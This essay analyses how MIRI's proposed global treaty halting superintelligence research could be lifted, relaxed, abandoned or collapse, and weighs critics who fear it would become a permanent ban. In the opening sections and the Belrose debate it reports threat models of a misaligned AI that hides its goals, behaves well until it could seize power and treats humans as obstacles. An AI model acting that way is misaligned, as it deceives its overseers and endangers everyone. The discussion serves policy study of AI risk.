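# How a global halt on superintelligence would end

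## What the halt would stop, and what it means to end it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say openly that they are trying to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes that governments enforce a worldwide halt to the AI training and research that advances towards ASI, until people know how to build ASI safely. Much of the dispute about this proposal is over that condition for ending the halt.

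MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has spent years studying how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) profiles MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who left Google to join it in 2014 and now thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would develop goals nobody intended and would almost certainly end human life.

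The technical problem behind that prediction is alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour reliably match what its makers, or humanity, intend. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) divides alignment into outer and inner. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty because engineers do not write a modern AI's goals. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and they cannot tell from those numbers what goals the system has. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them other desires, such as a liking for sugar.

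A wrong goal matters more as the system grows more capable. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without human interference, so MIRI expects a misaligned ASI to treat humans as an obstacle. MIRI also doesn't expect trial and error to help, because a system with no chance of seizing power may behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it has one. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upwards of 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Many researchers would put it far lower, but the case for a treaty doesn't depend on MIRI's estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable by the standards governments apply to other hazards, such as nuclear power.

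### The draft Agreement

That paper, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, contains the full text of an example treaty (the draft Agreement). The United States and China lead a coalition that other states then join. The two governments form an Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and an expert agency called the Coalition Technical Body monitors AI and proposes changes to the limits on training. These limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The parties prohibit training above 10^24 operations (the Strict Threshold). For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report it beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it. Anyone may train freely below 10^22. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that predate the treaty. The leading models of 2025 had already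 exceeded the Strict Threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier that year, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25.

The coalition would enforce these limits mainly by controlling hardware, since frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that very few firms can make. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At full capacity, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach the monitored level and about two years to reach the prohibited one. The parties would also restrict research into more powerful or more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI. They could impose sanctions on anyone who still worked towards ASI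 and, as a last resort, use military strikes against them. People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could keep building narrow systems for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

A long halt depends heavily on the research restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and a year later it would fall below the monitored range. A limit on computation alone would therefore delay superintelligence by years, but MIRI wants a delay of decades. Research is hard to police, because a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new approach to AI.

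Letting people keep using existing AI also assumes that it is safe to run. Scher and colleagues chose their numbers with the models of mid-2025 in mind. They warn that once someone trains a system that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, or that can automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control the running of models, using more invasive measures than those in the draft. The later the halt begins, the less likely this version of it is to be enough.

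### Four endings

If the halt takes effect, it could end in four ways: it could be fully lifted, it could be relaxed in steps, a state could withdraw, or it could collapse.

In a full lifting, the parties decide together that the danger has passed and remove the prohibition. They could keep the chip registers and the inspectors in case something went wrong. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, separates this ability to monitor and restrict AI development, which it calls an "off switch", from the long halt that humanity would probably use it for. Companies might not go back to racing each other, either. Scher and colleagues suggest a single AI project under global monitoring as one possible arrangement.

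Stepwise relaxation splits the same decision into many smaller ones. The parties might raise the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 operations and watch what happens, exempt a class of scientific models, or approve a training method that had been off limits. If raising the threshold looks like a mistake, they can lower it again, though they cannot recall a model once copies of it have spread. Nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it, which is why the draft limits computation instead of ability. Even if regulators moved in small steps, they would not know which step would be dangerous.

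When one government withdraws from a treaty, the others remain bound by it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, survived North Korea's departure. Under the draft Agreement, a departing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining parties could still act against it if it began working towards ASI. The halt could probably survive the exit of a small country without much of an AI industry, but it could hardly survive that of the United States or China. Scher and colleagues point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded in 1987 for an unlimited time. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty's terms.

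Collapse means the halt ends, or stops working, without a joint decision to end it. Governments might break the rules openly. They might also keep professing support for the treaty while a secret state project trains AI systems it forbids, or while more efficient methods make its thresholds ineffective. In that case, most of the world could believe the halt was still in place until somebody built ASI.

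It can be hard to tell a collapse of the halt from a deliberate decision to end it. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders who suspect that a hidden project is close to success and must weigh that risk against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building ASI themselves. If they chose to build, they would be making a decision, and might follow every procedure, but they would be acting out of fear of a rival, without anyone having shown that ASI was safe. Of the four endings, only full lifting and stepwise relaxation allow for safety to be shown first, and neither guarantees that it will be.

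### An open-ended halt and a permanent ban

Most proposals for a shorter pause include an end point. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, sorts pause proposals by type. The six-month pause that thousands of people requested in an open letter that year would have ended on a fixed date. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developers stop just short of dangerous AI, use their lead to do safety research, and resume when less careful rivals are about to catch up. A regulatory pause ends once there is an agency that can examine new models. A total stop has no set end point. MIRI's halt is of this type, so the draft Agreement has unlimited duration.

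MIRI wants progress towards ASI to stop until ASI can be aligned, not permanently. The word "premature" in the draft's title reflects the same idea. Scher and colleagues write that the wait could last decades, and MIRI thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers. In a 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues connect their draft to a public statement from late 2025. Its tens of thousands of signatories wanted superintelligence prohibited until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

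In practice, though, the two could be very hard to tell apart. Both would have the same inspectors, thresholds and criminal penalties, and an open-ended halt continues unless somebody acts to end it. MIRI's intention would make a practical difference only if researchers solved the problem, others could recognise that they had solved it, and the governments able to lift the halt then agreed to do so.

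MIRI's own premises make a solution especially hard to recognise. MIRI holds that no amount of testing in artificial settings can show that an ASI is genuinely friendly, and that a theory of alignment is only really tested when the system could actually take over. If so, the evidence for lifting the halt would have to come from theory and from experience with weaker systems, and a cautious official could always ask for more.

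A halt may not last forever. According to Astral Codex Ten, most participants in the 2023 debate thought a pause would have to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would one day let people train dangerous AI on a laptop, and governments would be unwilling to impose the controls needed to prevent it. But they were predicting a collapse rather than an orderly exit. Some people may also want the halt to continue. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a family of plans for a global pause lasting decades, in which humanity either uses the time for research on alignment or on raising human intelligence, or takes steps to "fortify" the pause so that it can last indefinitely.

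How the halt would end depends on what condition must be met before the parties lift it and who decides whether it has been met. Governments could agree on an exact condition and then deadlock over whether researchers had met it, or they could appoint a trusted judge without a definite standard to apply. Under the draft Agreement, the United States and China would make the final decision by consensus, so either could keep the halt going alone.

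The experts who advised them might not agree either. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose saw developers' success in making language models behave as a sign that alignment was going fairly well. Others replied that a deceptive system would look the same from the outside, and the participants never settled the point. MIRI thinks that very few people can tell a sound alignment proposal from a lethal one, and that many have incentives to oversell their own. It makes this argument against a crash programme to solve alignment, but a panel certifying the solution would have to rely on the same few people.

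MIRI argues that the halt should last until there is a scientific consensus that ASI can be built without destroying humanity, with the exact conditions still open to debate. Critics reply that a halt with such a vague end point would continue indefinitely or break down. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned of temporary moratoria that became permanent, and Belrose warned of bitter conflict among governments over when to end the halt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would write the restart into the deal from the beginning. In its Plan A, the United States and China slow AI down and reach ASI in 2040.

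## What MIRI says about ending the halt

MIRI's fullest account of how the halt should end is one paragraph of its 2025 paper. Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous". They then list four conditions that governments might require before lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has spent years successfully solving alignment problems
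- an established consensus that the methods for aligning ASI work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

Scher and colleagues write that world leaders might also want to solve or reduce some social problems first, such as unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability. They say only that the conditions "may include" these things.

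The first two conditions depend on what researchers have learned. Requiring a record that takes years to build also sets a minimum length for the halt, since even a researcher who found the answer in the first month would have to wait for the field to show that its methods kept working. Governments could meet the other two conditions whenever they chose. The monitored project is an odd condition for ending the halt, because that project would presumably go on to build ASI. MIRI seems to mean that the general prohibition would give way to one supervised exception, with everyone else still barred.

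The social conditions are harder to define. No government has ever finished dealing with unemployment, so a government that wanted to prolong the halt could always cite it as a reason. Scher and colleagues raise these problems because they expect that even if somebody solved alignment quickly, leaders would want at least some years to prepare for ASI's effects on jobs and the balance of power.

MIRI's later texts do not change the list. Scher and colleagues published the conference version of their paper in July 2026 with that paragraph unchanged. MIRI's May 2026 summary covers all fifteen articles of the treaty but gives no conditions for lifting the halt. It ends by describing the agreement as "breathing room" in which to strengthen coordination and research the safe design of superhuman minds.

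### Why MIRI sets no date

MIRI argues against writing an end date into the treaty because nobody knows how hard alignment is, so nobody knows what date to set. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but they think it might not be enough. If solving alignment took fifteen years and the treaty expired after five, companies would go back to building ASI without a solution.

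A halt with no end date is also easier to shorten than a short one is to extend. If alignment turns out to be easy, the parties can agree to end the halt early. If they have agreed to a five-year halt and alignment turns out to be hard, they have to negotiate a second treaty, perhaps when one of them thinks it would win a race. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for a long halt, even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is acceptable.

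The wait might be much shorter if AI could do the alignment research. OpenAI once had a team working toward this, and Scher and colleagues say it is a key focus of one of Anthropic's teams. They grant that the approach might work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need either to trust these systems or to get useful work out of them without trusting them, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of doing either.

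I find no weakness in this as an argument against a halt that expires automatically.

### Why MIRI does not want a permanent halt

*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with "No." According to the page, given enough time, researchers would probably find much cheaper ways of creating AI, or some rogue group would get around the ban. The page adds that other technology will keep advancing, and that if the halt lasts for several decades, humanity will have to deal with genetic engineering that makes some people significantly more intelligent.

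MIRI also thinks a permanent halt would be wrong. It guesses that keeping humanity at its present level of ability forever would take draconian control of what people think and do. Even without such control, MIRI would consider a permanent halt a poor choice, because it wants humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be. It doesn't think people have to accept the risks of AI now to have such a future.

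MIRI's preferred way to end the halt is to use the time to make human researchers much more intelligent by biological means, so that they could get the transition to ASI right on the first attempt, though it allows that there may be other ways. The treaty paper's list of conditions doesn't mention this approach. The approach is compatible with those conditions, since more intelligent researchers might be the ones who build the mature alignment field, but a government that read only the treaty paper would not learn that MIRI prefers it.

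A footnote on the same page of If Anyone Builds It raises a problem for any plan to end the halt that depends on research. Researchers studying existing models might learn to design AI deliberately instead of growing it through training. But MIRI expects them to reach a partial understanding long before a full one, and that could be enough to build AI far more cheaply but not to align it. Some of the research needed to end the halt safely could therefore make the halt easier to violate.

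The treaty paper also includes a six-stage path to artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the first four stages, the United States and China go from joint declarations to a treaty in force. In stage five, "Solving for ASI", the world works on the problems of alignment, misuse, concentration of power and social disruption. In stage six, it puts the solutions into practice and builds ASI safely. Scher and colleagues call the path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and describe stage six in one sentence. The path is good evidence of what MIRI wants, but it gives governments very little guidance on how to achieve it.

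### What the treaty text provides

None of the four conditions appears in the articles of the draft Agreement. The closest text is a phrase in the preamble about preventing ASI "under present conditions". Article I prohibits the development of ASI "by any means", and Article II defines ASI as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A perfectly aligned ASI would presumably also have that capability, even though it wouldn't use it. Solving alignment would therefore not make ASI legal unless the parties also changed the treaty.

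The United States and China would end the halt under Article XIV, which lets the Executive Council amend the treaty by consensus. The Council must send a proposed amendment to all the parties and explain the reasons for it. Other governments can recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. The United States and China could therefore lift the halt worldwide even if every other country objected, and the other countries could not lift it without them. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small on purpose, so that fewer governments have to agree before anything can change. This is a point in MIRI's favour, because little would prevent Washington and Beijing from ending the halt if both wanted to. But they could also end it for commercial reasons, without having met any of the four conditions.

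Article XIV also requires a review conference every three years. The Council must invite all the parties, who assess whether the treaty is achieving its purposes. A delegate could argue there that the halt is no longer necessary, but the conference has no power to lift it, and nobody has to put the question on the agenda.

Under Article XIII, the Coalition Technical Body can test models that developers have trained within the limits, to see whether the limits need changing. The results could support loosening or tightening the limits, but the testers would mostly be looking for reasons to tighten them. Scher and colleagues explain that the reviews exist to keep track of AI in case it advances despite the ban, and they want testers to look for dangerous abilities and for training data aimed at automating AI research. According to MIRI's summary, the details stay secret unless the Director-General,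 who heads the technical body, thinks releasing them is necessary to reduce the chance of extinction. Outside scientists might therefore see little of the evidence about how models behave during the halt.

Under Article III, the Director-General can also immediately change the training thresholds, the boundaries of restricted research, and the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring if waiting would create a security risk. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

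Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in jeopardy. During that year, the party must give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. So even a government that withdrew because it believed ASI had become safe to build would leave without the means to build it.

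The draft also does little to help the halt end sooner. Article VII puts the technical body in charge of developing better ways to monitor chips and obliges the parties to support that work. No article does the same for alignment research, although two of MIRI's four conditions depend on it.

### Raising the Strict Threshold to 10^25

Suppose that, some years into the halt, the technical body's staff want to begin a gradual exit by raising the Strict Threshold from 10^24 operations to 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10^25, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. Developers could train a more capable model than GPT-4 with the same computation, because they would have better methods than OpenAI had then. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold increase in computation has about the same effect as two years of progress in methods.

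The staff would start with evidence from their technical reviews. These cover models trained with up to 10^24 operations, plus any larger ones the technical body has exempted, so the staff would mostly be extrapolating. The Director-General would then propose the change to the Executive Council.

The Director-General might try to bypass the Council and raise a limit by declaring an emergency, for instance if a country outside the treaty were getting ahead. It would be hard to argue that leaving the limit alone creates a security risk, but if the attempt succeeded, the thirty days it allowed would be plenty of time to train a model. By the figures in Scher and colleagues, a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips needs under three hours to perform 10^24 operations, so it would need a little over a day to perform 10^25. The old limit would return at the end of the month, but the new model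 would still exist. The separate requirement for approval by both American and Chinese inspectors prevents this, because it lets either government stop the run.

Suppose the proposal reaches the Council, and the United States supports it but China objects. Under Articles III and XIV, the technical body can change a threshold unless a Council member vetoes the change. The commentary on Article XIV is stricter and treats any relaxation of the thresholds as needing the Council's consensus. The difference would matter if a government stayed silent, but China's objection is enough to block the change under either reading. China could also block an amendment, since amendments need consensus too, so the Strict Threshold stays at 10^24.

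China would not have to give a reason for its veto. It might doubt the evidence, or it might be behind in chip manufacturing and prefer that nobody train large models. The articles contain no way to break a tie and no outside body to hear an appeal. The technical body could propose the change again, and other governments could complain at the next review conference. The United States could ask for an exemption for one kind of training, such as medical AI, but China could veto that as well. The United States could also withdraw, but it would lose its chips.

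Even if China had agreed, the effect would have been limited. Each run would need the approval of both sets of inspectors and could use only training techniques on an approved list. The stricter limit on further training of older models would stay at 10^23 until it was changed too. Adding more governments to the Council, which the draft allows, would add more vetoes.

A veto can also block tightening. If researchers found a way to train AI with much less computation, the Director-General could cut the Strict Threshold to 10^23 for thirty days, but either government could then restore the old limit by refusing to approve the change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. After another discovery like that, a threshold frozen at 10^24 would allow almost as much as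 10^25 had allowed before, so the single veto that keeps the halt formally in place may also make it ineffective.

MIRI has published a version without this veto, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has a council of fifteen governments, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the council can't reach consensus on a threshold within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could raise the limit to 10^25, even if the United States and China both objected. Exempting a single project takes a two-thirds majority, so it could be harder to allow one medical model than to relax the rule for everyone. Neither superpower seems likely to accept this arrangement, which is probably the best argument for the veto.

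### Why MIRI makes the halt hard to change

The main reason is that setting the threshold too high could, on MIRI's view, lead to the death of everyone, while setting it too low would deprive the world of some useful AI. Nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. Scher and colleagues therefore recommend conservative limits, and they present the treaty's resistance to short-term pressure as a strength. A government facing an election or a recession would have a strong incentive to let its companies train larger models, but it couldn't lawfully do so without persuading its main rival to agree.

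MIRI wants to deter countries from withdrawing because if one left in order to race, others might follow. It mentions harsher measures that it chose to leave out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

In the commentary on Article XIV, Scher and colleagues also say they want careful review of major revisions partly because overzealous officials might otherwise impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. Critics of the halt might welcome this reason, because it means the high bar for revisions, which makes the halt hard to end, is also meant to keep it from expanding.

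Scher and colleagues leave the exit conditions open. They describe many of their numbers as guesses and expect governments to negotiate the real text with expert advice. They also think the list of problems to solve before building ASI could change as people learn more about it. Leaving the conditions open is reasonable, because if diplomats had written a test for safe AI into a treaty in 2015, it would probably have been useless for the language models of 2025.

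This explains why the draft has no fixed test, but not why it has no procedure for choosing one. The treaty could name a body to propose exit conditions and set a deadline for its report, while leaving the conditions themselves for later. The draft is quite exact about other things. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint from another party and 120 days to register its large chip clusters, and inspectors can make at most 20 surprise visits a year to any one country. Scher and colleagues worked out in detail how to start and maintain the halt, but left the question of how to end it to later leaders, who would know more than they did.

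### Starting the halt late

The draft depends on stopping AI progress in time, and Scher and colleagues want it to stop before anyone creates systems that could automate AI research. In their August 2025 commentary, they judged that using existing models would not obviously bring ASI much closer. They cited forecasts that AI research would be automated sometime between 2028 and 2033.

By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. The draft has no measure of how much automation is too much, so nobody can say exactly when AI reaches that point, but the assumption behind the draft is much weaker than it was. Scher and colleagues didn't revise it in the July 2026 conference version, which still focuses on preventing training.

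A halt that began now would therefore probably need controls on running models as well as on training them, and the parties would have to decide when to lift each. They might allow people to run the old models freely long before allowing anyone to train new ones, or do the reverse if a newly trained model were easier to trust. MIRI's four conditions don't distinguish between the two kinds of control.

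The controls on running models could also be very expensive. Under Article VII, if the technical body cannot verify that chips are doing only permitted work, their owners must switch them off. Scher and colleagues warn that such verification will become harder as AI improves and might become impossible. Governments that had to shut down AI services their economies relied on would face much more pressure to end the halt, even if no one had solved alignment.

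If governments left the models running, some people could use them to develop training methods that need less computing power. The technical body would then have to keep lowering its thresholds to hold AI at the same level, and both governments would have to agree each time.

The same models might also speed up alignment research, so that the halt could safely end sooner. To get that benefit without the danger, governments would have to let researchers use the models for alignment but prevent anyone from using them to make AI more capable. Inspectors would need to tell the two uses apart from what a model was doing, and Scher and colleagues were already unsure in 2025 how well anyone could monitor the use of much weaker systems.

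## The objection that the halt would become a permanent ban

Many critics of MIRI's proposed halt agree that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they worry that governments would stop AI development to buy time and then never let it resume. Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers, made early versions of this argument in the 2023 debate about pausing AI.

### Barnett's case that a pause would not end

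Barnett divides past moratoriums on technology into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research was brief, while the bans on human cloning have no end in sight. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. A twenty-year halt that ends well could also fit that description, so his estimate is not the chance of a permanent ban.

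Barnett describes three ways this could happen. Governments might openly pass an indefinite ban. They might extend a temporary one, as Germany did in 2011 when it ordered a three-month nuclear moratorium and then made it part of a complete phase-out. Or regulators might keep adding requirements until AI development was legal only in name, which is roughly what he thinks happened to new nuclear plants in the United States. The people who asked for a short pause couldn't prevent any of this, because others might want to keep it for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs.

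Barnett also thinks a pause on AI would be unusually hard to end. If the main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, developers may have no way to prove that a new system is safe. He doubts they could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

His other reason is what researchers call overhang. During a pause, chips would keep getting better and cheaper. If governments then lifted the limits, developers could use all that computing power at once, and AI might become much more capable very quickly. The longer the pause lasted, the bigger the jump would be. A government that had paused out of caution would therefore have even more reason to keep the limits after twenty years.

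Belrose calculates that if chip performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after a twenty-year one. She assumes that a realistic pause would not restrict hardware research. MIRI's draft does restrict it, and the parties could raise the training limits in steps, so the overhang should be smaller. But factories could keep making AI chips for monitored facilities, so the world's stock of chips could still grow substantially.

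### The risk of tyranny

Barnett argues that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. He points out that countries have failed to stop one another from becoming tax havens, and that a country could gain far more by breaking a pause on AI. He cites an estimate that training human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. MIRI's draft sets its Strict Threshold at the same number of operations.

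The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms cut the cost even faster, and they often come from small teams that publish their ideas. Governments would have to police what people normally regard as free speech to stop this work. Barnett fears that the distrust and corruption from this policing would remain after the pause ended, much as voting in eastern Germany still differs from voting in the west.

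Belrose thinks governments probably couldn't establish a global pause that worked, and that if they could, the institutions enforcing it would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. She counts such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe, like human extinction. She doesn't argue the point at length and mostly relies on Barnett's case for it.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that a government could abuse some elements of their plan, such as the tracking of researchers. They think the present course is worse, because if a private company built an aligned ASI, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They also suggest safeguards, such as giving the enforcers narrow powers and making their work transparent.

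This is a fair answer for the early years of a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and governments could probably keep track of most of them without watching everybody else. If people could train dangerous AI on home computers, governments would have to watch millions. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They rely on the research restrictions to make such monitoring unnecessary, so whether a long halt would need a police state depends mostly on how well those restrictions work.

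### Bostrom's warning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the idea that superintelligence could be dangerous, but he now worries about halting it for too long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that for people alive today, even a high risk from superintelligence may be worth taking, since the technology might cure ageing and disease. He lists ways a pause could backfire, including that a moratorium sold as brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban". In a footnote, he remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to want superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

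It is normal for treaties to have unlimited duration, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But hardly anyone wants the ban on chemical weapons to end, whereas MIRI uses the same clause for a prohibition it hopes to lift.

Bostrom suggests how officials could put off the decision forever without meaning to. He compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. On the planned launch day for ASI, the danger would be immediate and the benefits would still lie ahead, so they would choose a later date, and they might do the same when that date came. Endless delay could also happen without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, they may personally do better by waiting a few decades. By then, other people will be in charge, with their own reasons to wait. Heads of government are often old, which weakens this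 second explanation a little.

Bostrom thinks the risk of a permanent ban depends on who imposes the pause. A company that slows down while it is ahead can't wait forever, because a competitor will catch up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes out of a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. He considers a tightly enforced global prohibition the most likely to become permanent, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere else. MIRI proposes this kind of prohibition, but it does so to remove the pressure from competitors, which would end a pause whether or not anyone had made AI safe.

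### The dispute over MIRI's exit plan

In November 2025, soon after MIRI published its draft, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project discussed it online with Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon and works at the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. Larsen prefers a plan in which governments slow AI down but let it continue under their control. Arnold didn't accept that such a plan offers more of a way out than MIRI's. He argued that MIRI's treaty creates an international body that can change the rules, and that this body could make a judgement once researchers produced credible safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Anything more specific felt "pretty fake" to him, and he would leave the decision to people who will know more than anyone does now.

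Larsen replied that if the body started approving AI development, the world would basically be back to following his own plan. He mainly objected that MIRI's treaty includes no measures to speed up practical safety research and slows it substantially. He thought it reasonable to summarise this as not having a good exit plan.

Larsen would let developers build more capable AI once they could show that they had it under control, meaning it couldn't do serious harm even if misaligned. Researchers might then get it to help with alignment. He isn't confident that this would work, and is sympathetic to instead pausing until people can make humans more intelligent.

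Another participant thought the treaty body could solve this problem. Safety researchers who needed more computing power for an experiment could apply for it, and if independent experts agreed that they needed it, the body could have a data centre built for them. This seems workable, but under MIRI's draft it would be an exception to the rules, and either the United States or China could block it.

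### Three separate objections

When critics complain that the halt has no exit, they may mean any of three things:

- MIRI has not stated criteria for lifting it.
- Nobody could meet the criteria, or check that someone had.
- The governments in charge would have no incentive to lift it, even if researchers had met the criteria.

A critic needs different evidence for each of these, and a good reply to one may not touch the others.

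### Whether the criteria are missing

In 2026 a commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) made the same objection to a pause proposal by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what would end it and who would decide, but it hadn't specified either.

MIRI's paper lists four conditions for ending the halt, but the treaty's articles contain none of them, so the complaint is literally true only of the articles. To show that this omission matters, a critic would have to show that people could write useful criteria today and that including them in the treaty would change what governments did later.

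This gap is also common in treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, along with the 1922 treaty that limited warships. None of them states specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave. Finke still thinks the question deserves more attention, because governments will want to know how an agreement would end before they sign it.

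Some supporters of a prohibition would say that critics have misunderstood it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the prohibition proposed in 2025 is not a ban in the usual sense, but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Drug regulation works this way and is not usually called a ban on medicine. But unlike a drug company, which can find out what trials the regulator wants, an AI company under MIRI's halt could not find out what it had to show.

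Supporters may also have a political reason to stay vague. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's objection that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Tens of thousands of people could sign the 2025 statement without agreeing on what would count as safe, and more exact criteria would probably have put some of them off.

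Arnold's reply is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact test now. But neither his reply nor MIRI's own reasons for leaving the conditions open explains why the treaty has no procedure for setting them later. His point that rival plans are no more specific is weaker. Vague criteria might let developers resume too early under a plan that schedules a restart, whereas an open-ended halt continues until the parties agree that the criteria have been met.

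### Whether anyone could meet the criteria

A critic who makes this objection has to show either that alignment research can't succeed during a halt or that nobody could recognise success. The critic also has to show that this would remain true for decades, since MIRI is willing to wait that long.

Belrose argues that a halt would stall alignment research. She thinks alignment improves when researchers test methods on real systems and correct what goes wrong. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no more powerful than GPT-4. She compares this to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory. She thinks they achieved very little, and notes that MIRI considers its own work from that time a failure. She also sees alignment research and the work that makes AI more capable as almost inseparable,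 so that governments couldn't stop one without badly damaging the other.

Part of this is out of date. If a halt began in late 2026, researchers could spend years studying models far more capable than GPT-4. But the draft treaty would limit how much further they could train those models and which methods they could use. One participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out that besides time, alignment research needs money, talented people, computing power, and capable AI both to experiment on and to use as an assistant. MIRI replies, in effect, that AI good enough to solve the hard parts would already be too dangerous to build. Rewording the treaty would not settle that disagreement.

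Recognising success is a separate problem. Finke wants a condition for relaxing the limits to be accurate, meaning it reflects the real level of risk, and verifiable, meaning everyone can tell when it holds. These two aims generally conflict. A fixed date is perfectly verifiable but has little to do with the risk. Finke rates progress in safety research, which two of MIRI's conditions require, as high in accuracy and medium in verifiability. A global AI project, another of MIRI's conditions, gets the opposite ratings. Anyone could see whether the project existed, but its existence wouldn't show that ASI was safe.

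Governments could leave the judgement to a council of experts, but they would still have to decide what to ask it. Finke suggests they could ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. A government that cared more about unemployment, or was willing to take more risk, might reject the experts' answer or refuse to sign a treaty that bound it to accept one.

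MIRI asks for a consensus among scientists, who often reach one without proof, so Barnett's prediction that proof could take centuries is not a direct objection to MIRI's conditions. But MIRI also believes that no test can show an ASI to be friendly, which gives scientists less on which to base a consensus. This supports a weaker objection, that even if the conditions can be met, it would be very hard by MIRI's own account to tell when someone had met them. Arnold expects later decision-makers to know more. They probably will, but Belrose and Larsen doubt that they would learn enough under a halt that restricts so much research.

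### Whether governments would want to lift it

This objection succeeds only if the people in charge of the halt gain from delay, or at least lose little by it, and nobody else can force them to end it. The halt also has to hold, because one that breaks down can't become permanent.

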